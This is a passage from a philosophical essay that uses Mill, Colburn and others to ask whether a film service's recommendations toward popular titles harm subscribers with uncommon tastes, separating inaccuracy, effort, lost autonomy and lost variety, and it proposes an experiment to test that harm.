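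For a film service, Mill's first reason corresponds to a bad prior and his second to an atypical subscriber. Both concern accuracy, and only the third describes a loss that could occur even if the service were perfect. Mill compares judgment to a muscle that grows stronger with use, and says that people who let others plan their lives need no ability except imitation. He thinks it matters what people are like as well as what they do. He says it would be a considerable loss to exchange people for machines in human form, even if the machines could build houses and try court cases.

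This argument about practice counts against good recommendations generally, not only against pressure to conform. A service that always offered Ruth the right slow drama would give her hardly any practice in choosing, while a page of unsuitable popular films at least makes her search. By this standard, a typical subscriber with excellent recommendations may lose more than Ruth does.

In *AI and Individuality*, Hédoin applies Mill to AI and distinguishes two kinds of loss. People notice when they lose a skill they can name. AI might also have deeper effects on how people turn information into ideas they regard as their own, and these would be harder to notice. That possibility is a reason to look for such effects, but it isn't evidence that they occur.

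Another of Mill's arguments is closer to the third case. He describes people who ask what is usually done instead of what would suit them, until "by dint of not following their own nature, they have no nature to follow." By then, they have no inclinations except toward what is customary. They might be quite content, so if Mill is right that they have lost something important, the loss would not show up as dissatisfaction.

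One might object that nobody has a fixed nature to lose. Perhaps Ruth loves slow dramas only because an aunt took her to see them. Mill can accept this, because he counts people's desires as their own when they express a nature that their own culture has developed and changed. But he does require people to take an active part in forming their tastes. Colburn's view is similar but requires less effort, since he thinks someone can endorse a way of life without ever having stopped to reflect on it.

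Mill says a man can't get a coat that fits unless a tailor makes it to measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. A film service tries to offer both a personalized page and a large catalogue. Shrinkage makes the page suit unusual people less well, so the catalogue matters more to them. If the company also makes the catalogue hard to search, it takes away their other way of finding films that suit them.

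### What other people lose

Mill separately argues that unusual people benefit everyone else. They try new ways of living, some of which others may adopt, and they keep old practices from becoming mechanical. He admits that only a few people's experiments would improve on what others already do. But he thinks that when the pressure of opinion is strong, the mere example of refusing to conform helps others.

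In a more modest example, 100 of a film service's thousand subscribers love slow dramas, and half of them come to prefer popular films. A collaborative filter then has fewer similar users from whom to predict what the other 50 will like, and the company has less reason to license slow dramas. The people who adapted may be satisfied, but their change has made the service worse for the others.

Ruth can therefore be harmed without other people being harmed, and they can be harmed without her. If she happily adapts, she feels no loss, but others may lose the benefit of her unusual taste. If she gets random errors and keeps her taste, she suffers, but other slow-drama fans may lose nothing. So we can't add other people's loss to Ruth's own complaint.

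It also doesn't give the company a good reason to keep Ruth unusual. If she sincerely wants to watch thrillers, the company would wrong her by refusing to recommend them so that other people can benefit from her taste. A better response to lost variety is to keep slow dramas in the catalogue and easy to find, which puts no pressure on anyone.

### The objection that the harm is counted twice

A sceptic can now go through everything that seemed bad about pressure to conform and give each item a more familiar name.

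| What seems to be wrong | More familiar name | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The errors always go the same way | Inaccuracy | The unusual person |
| An uncommon person must do more to get suitable service | Effort | The unusual person |
| Tastes change for reasons the person couldn't accept | Lost autonomy | The person who adapts |
| Fewer people keep and share uncommon tastes | Lost variety | Mostly other people |

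The sceptic says that once we have counted all four, we can't add conformity as a fifth harm. Dorsey makes a similar argument about adaptive preferences in general. According to Eftekhari's *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021), Dorsey holds that if an adaptive preference is bad, something other than the adaptation explains why, such as the person's poverty or lack of freedom. Eftekhari disagrees and argues that adaptive preferences can be irrational.

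The sceptic is right that conformity is not a fifth item, but it is more than worse service, because not all four items can be reduced to that. Inaccuracy is worse service by definition. Effort can reasonably count as worse service too, since a film that takes ten minutes to find is a worse offer than the same film at the top of the page. Lost autonomy isn't worse service, because Ruth can lose it while the page suits her perfectly. Lost variety may mean worse service for others, but not necessarily for her.

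That leaves lost autonomy as the only distinct harm to Ruth herself. If she accepts a popular film because searching takes too long, she is worse off, but her taste is still her own, and we have already counted the poor match and the effort of searching. Effort adds a further harm only if it leads her to think less of slow dramas without realising why.

Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, describes a related loss. People have desires about what to want, and Brown argues that recommenders frustrate these desires by relying on behaviour that reveals little about what people want to want. Ruth might click on thrillers whenever she is tired, although she would like to be someone who watches more demanding films. A service that goes by her clicks would be accurate about what she does but would work against her becoming the viewer she wants to be. This too can happen without any push toward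 the majority, for example if she clicked on obscure horror films that she wished she could resist.

### Friends, customs and real gains

Friends and customs also press people to conform, and nobody thinks that every friend who recommends a popular film harms Ruth. Mill would not accept this as a defence of the film service, since he considers the pressure of custom a serious harm. Custom is worse than software in one way, because Mill describes people treating harmless eccentricity almost as a crime, while the service doesn't subject Ruth to contempt.

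But Ruth can usually see what her friends are doing. When they tease her about slow dramas, she can argue with them, ask for their reasons or decide that they have bad taste. She can't tell from a page of popular films whether the service chose them based on data about her or because it has almost none. Since displayed ratings sway people less when they distrust the system, a predicted rating might affect Ruth much less if she knew that it was little more than the general average. To that extent, its influence depends on her not knowing this, as covert influence does.

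Most influence from recommendations is probably not covert in Colburn's strict sense. On his account, an influence undermines Ruth's autonomy only if she couldn't keep the resulting preference once she learned what caused it. She may never have asked why a thriller was on her page, but she could find out and go on enjoying it.

The sceptic can also point out that people gain a great deal from tastes they acquire from others. Ruth might never have tried a western without the service, and a love of westerns would enrich her life. Brown argues that recommenders can help people understand themselves by leading them to question who they are. A bad suggestion might make Ruth ask what she values in slow dramas and leave her with a clearer answer.

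These gains are important, and not every change toward the majority should be treated as a loss, but some changes can still do a distinct harm. Ruth's range grows if she adds westerns and keeps her love of slow dramas, but it shrinks if she comes to despise slow dramas because she can't find them. Elster notes that adaptive preferences usually involve thinking less of what is out of reach, while character planning involves thinking more of what is available. Colburn treats this as a typical sign, not a definition, but a service could look for it by checking whether people's ratings of their old favourites fall.

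Pressure to conform can harm Ruth even if nobody at the company intends it, which answers the last objection. Intentions affect only how much we should blame the company. In the model by Castro and colleagues, too, outputs become more alike without anyone wanting them to. Nobody intended to make the fox dislike grapes, but on Colburn's account he still lost some of his autonomy. And once a company knows that its pages can change people in this way, it can no longer call the effect an accident.

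### The narrowest claim that survives

A limited claim is still defensible despite these objections. A service can harm someone, apart from serving them badly, by giving them new wants that they couldn't keep if they recognised what caused them. This can happen even if they end up satisfied. Pressure toward the majority matters because it is steady and hard to escape, and because shrinkage puts most of it on people with uncommon tastes. The same pressure toward a minority taste would be just as bad for the person.

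For a film page, the harm is probably small and perhaps rare. It would matter more if software influenced what people wanted from their work, friendships or education, but the claim would still depend on showing that people's wants change in this way.

A field experiment could test this. Researchers could measure people's tastes and then randomly give some of them pages tilted toward popular films, others pages tilted equally far toward an uncommon taste, and the rest their usual pages. After several months, they could remove the tilt, make the whole catalogue easy to search and tell half of each group how they had chosen the pages. Several results would weaken the claim:

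- If people soon returned to their old tastes, they had only been settling for what was easy to find. The harm would then be mismatch and effort, which are parts of worse service.
- If the new tastes lasted and people kept them after learning where they came from, the tastes would look like ordinary acquired tastes, and perhaps like gains.
- If people came to like popular films more without liking their old favourites less, there would be little sign of sour grapes.
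- If people with uncommon tastes changed no more than anyone else, the harm would not be a special problem for them.

The claim would be stronger if people came to dislike their old favourite films while these were hard to find, and changed their minds once they understood why.
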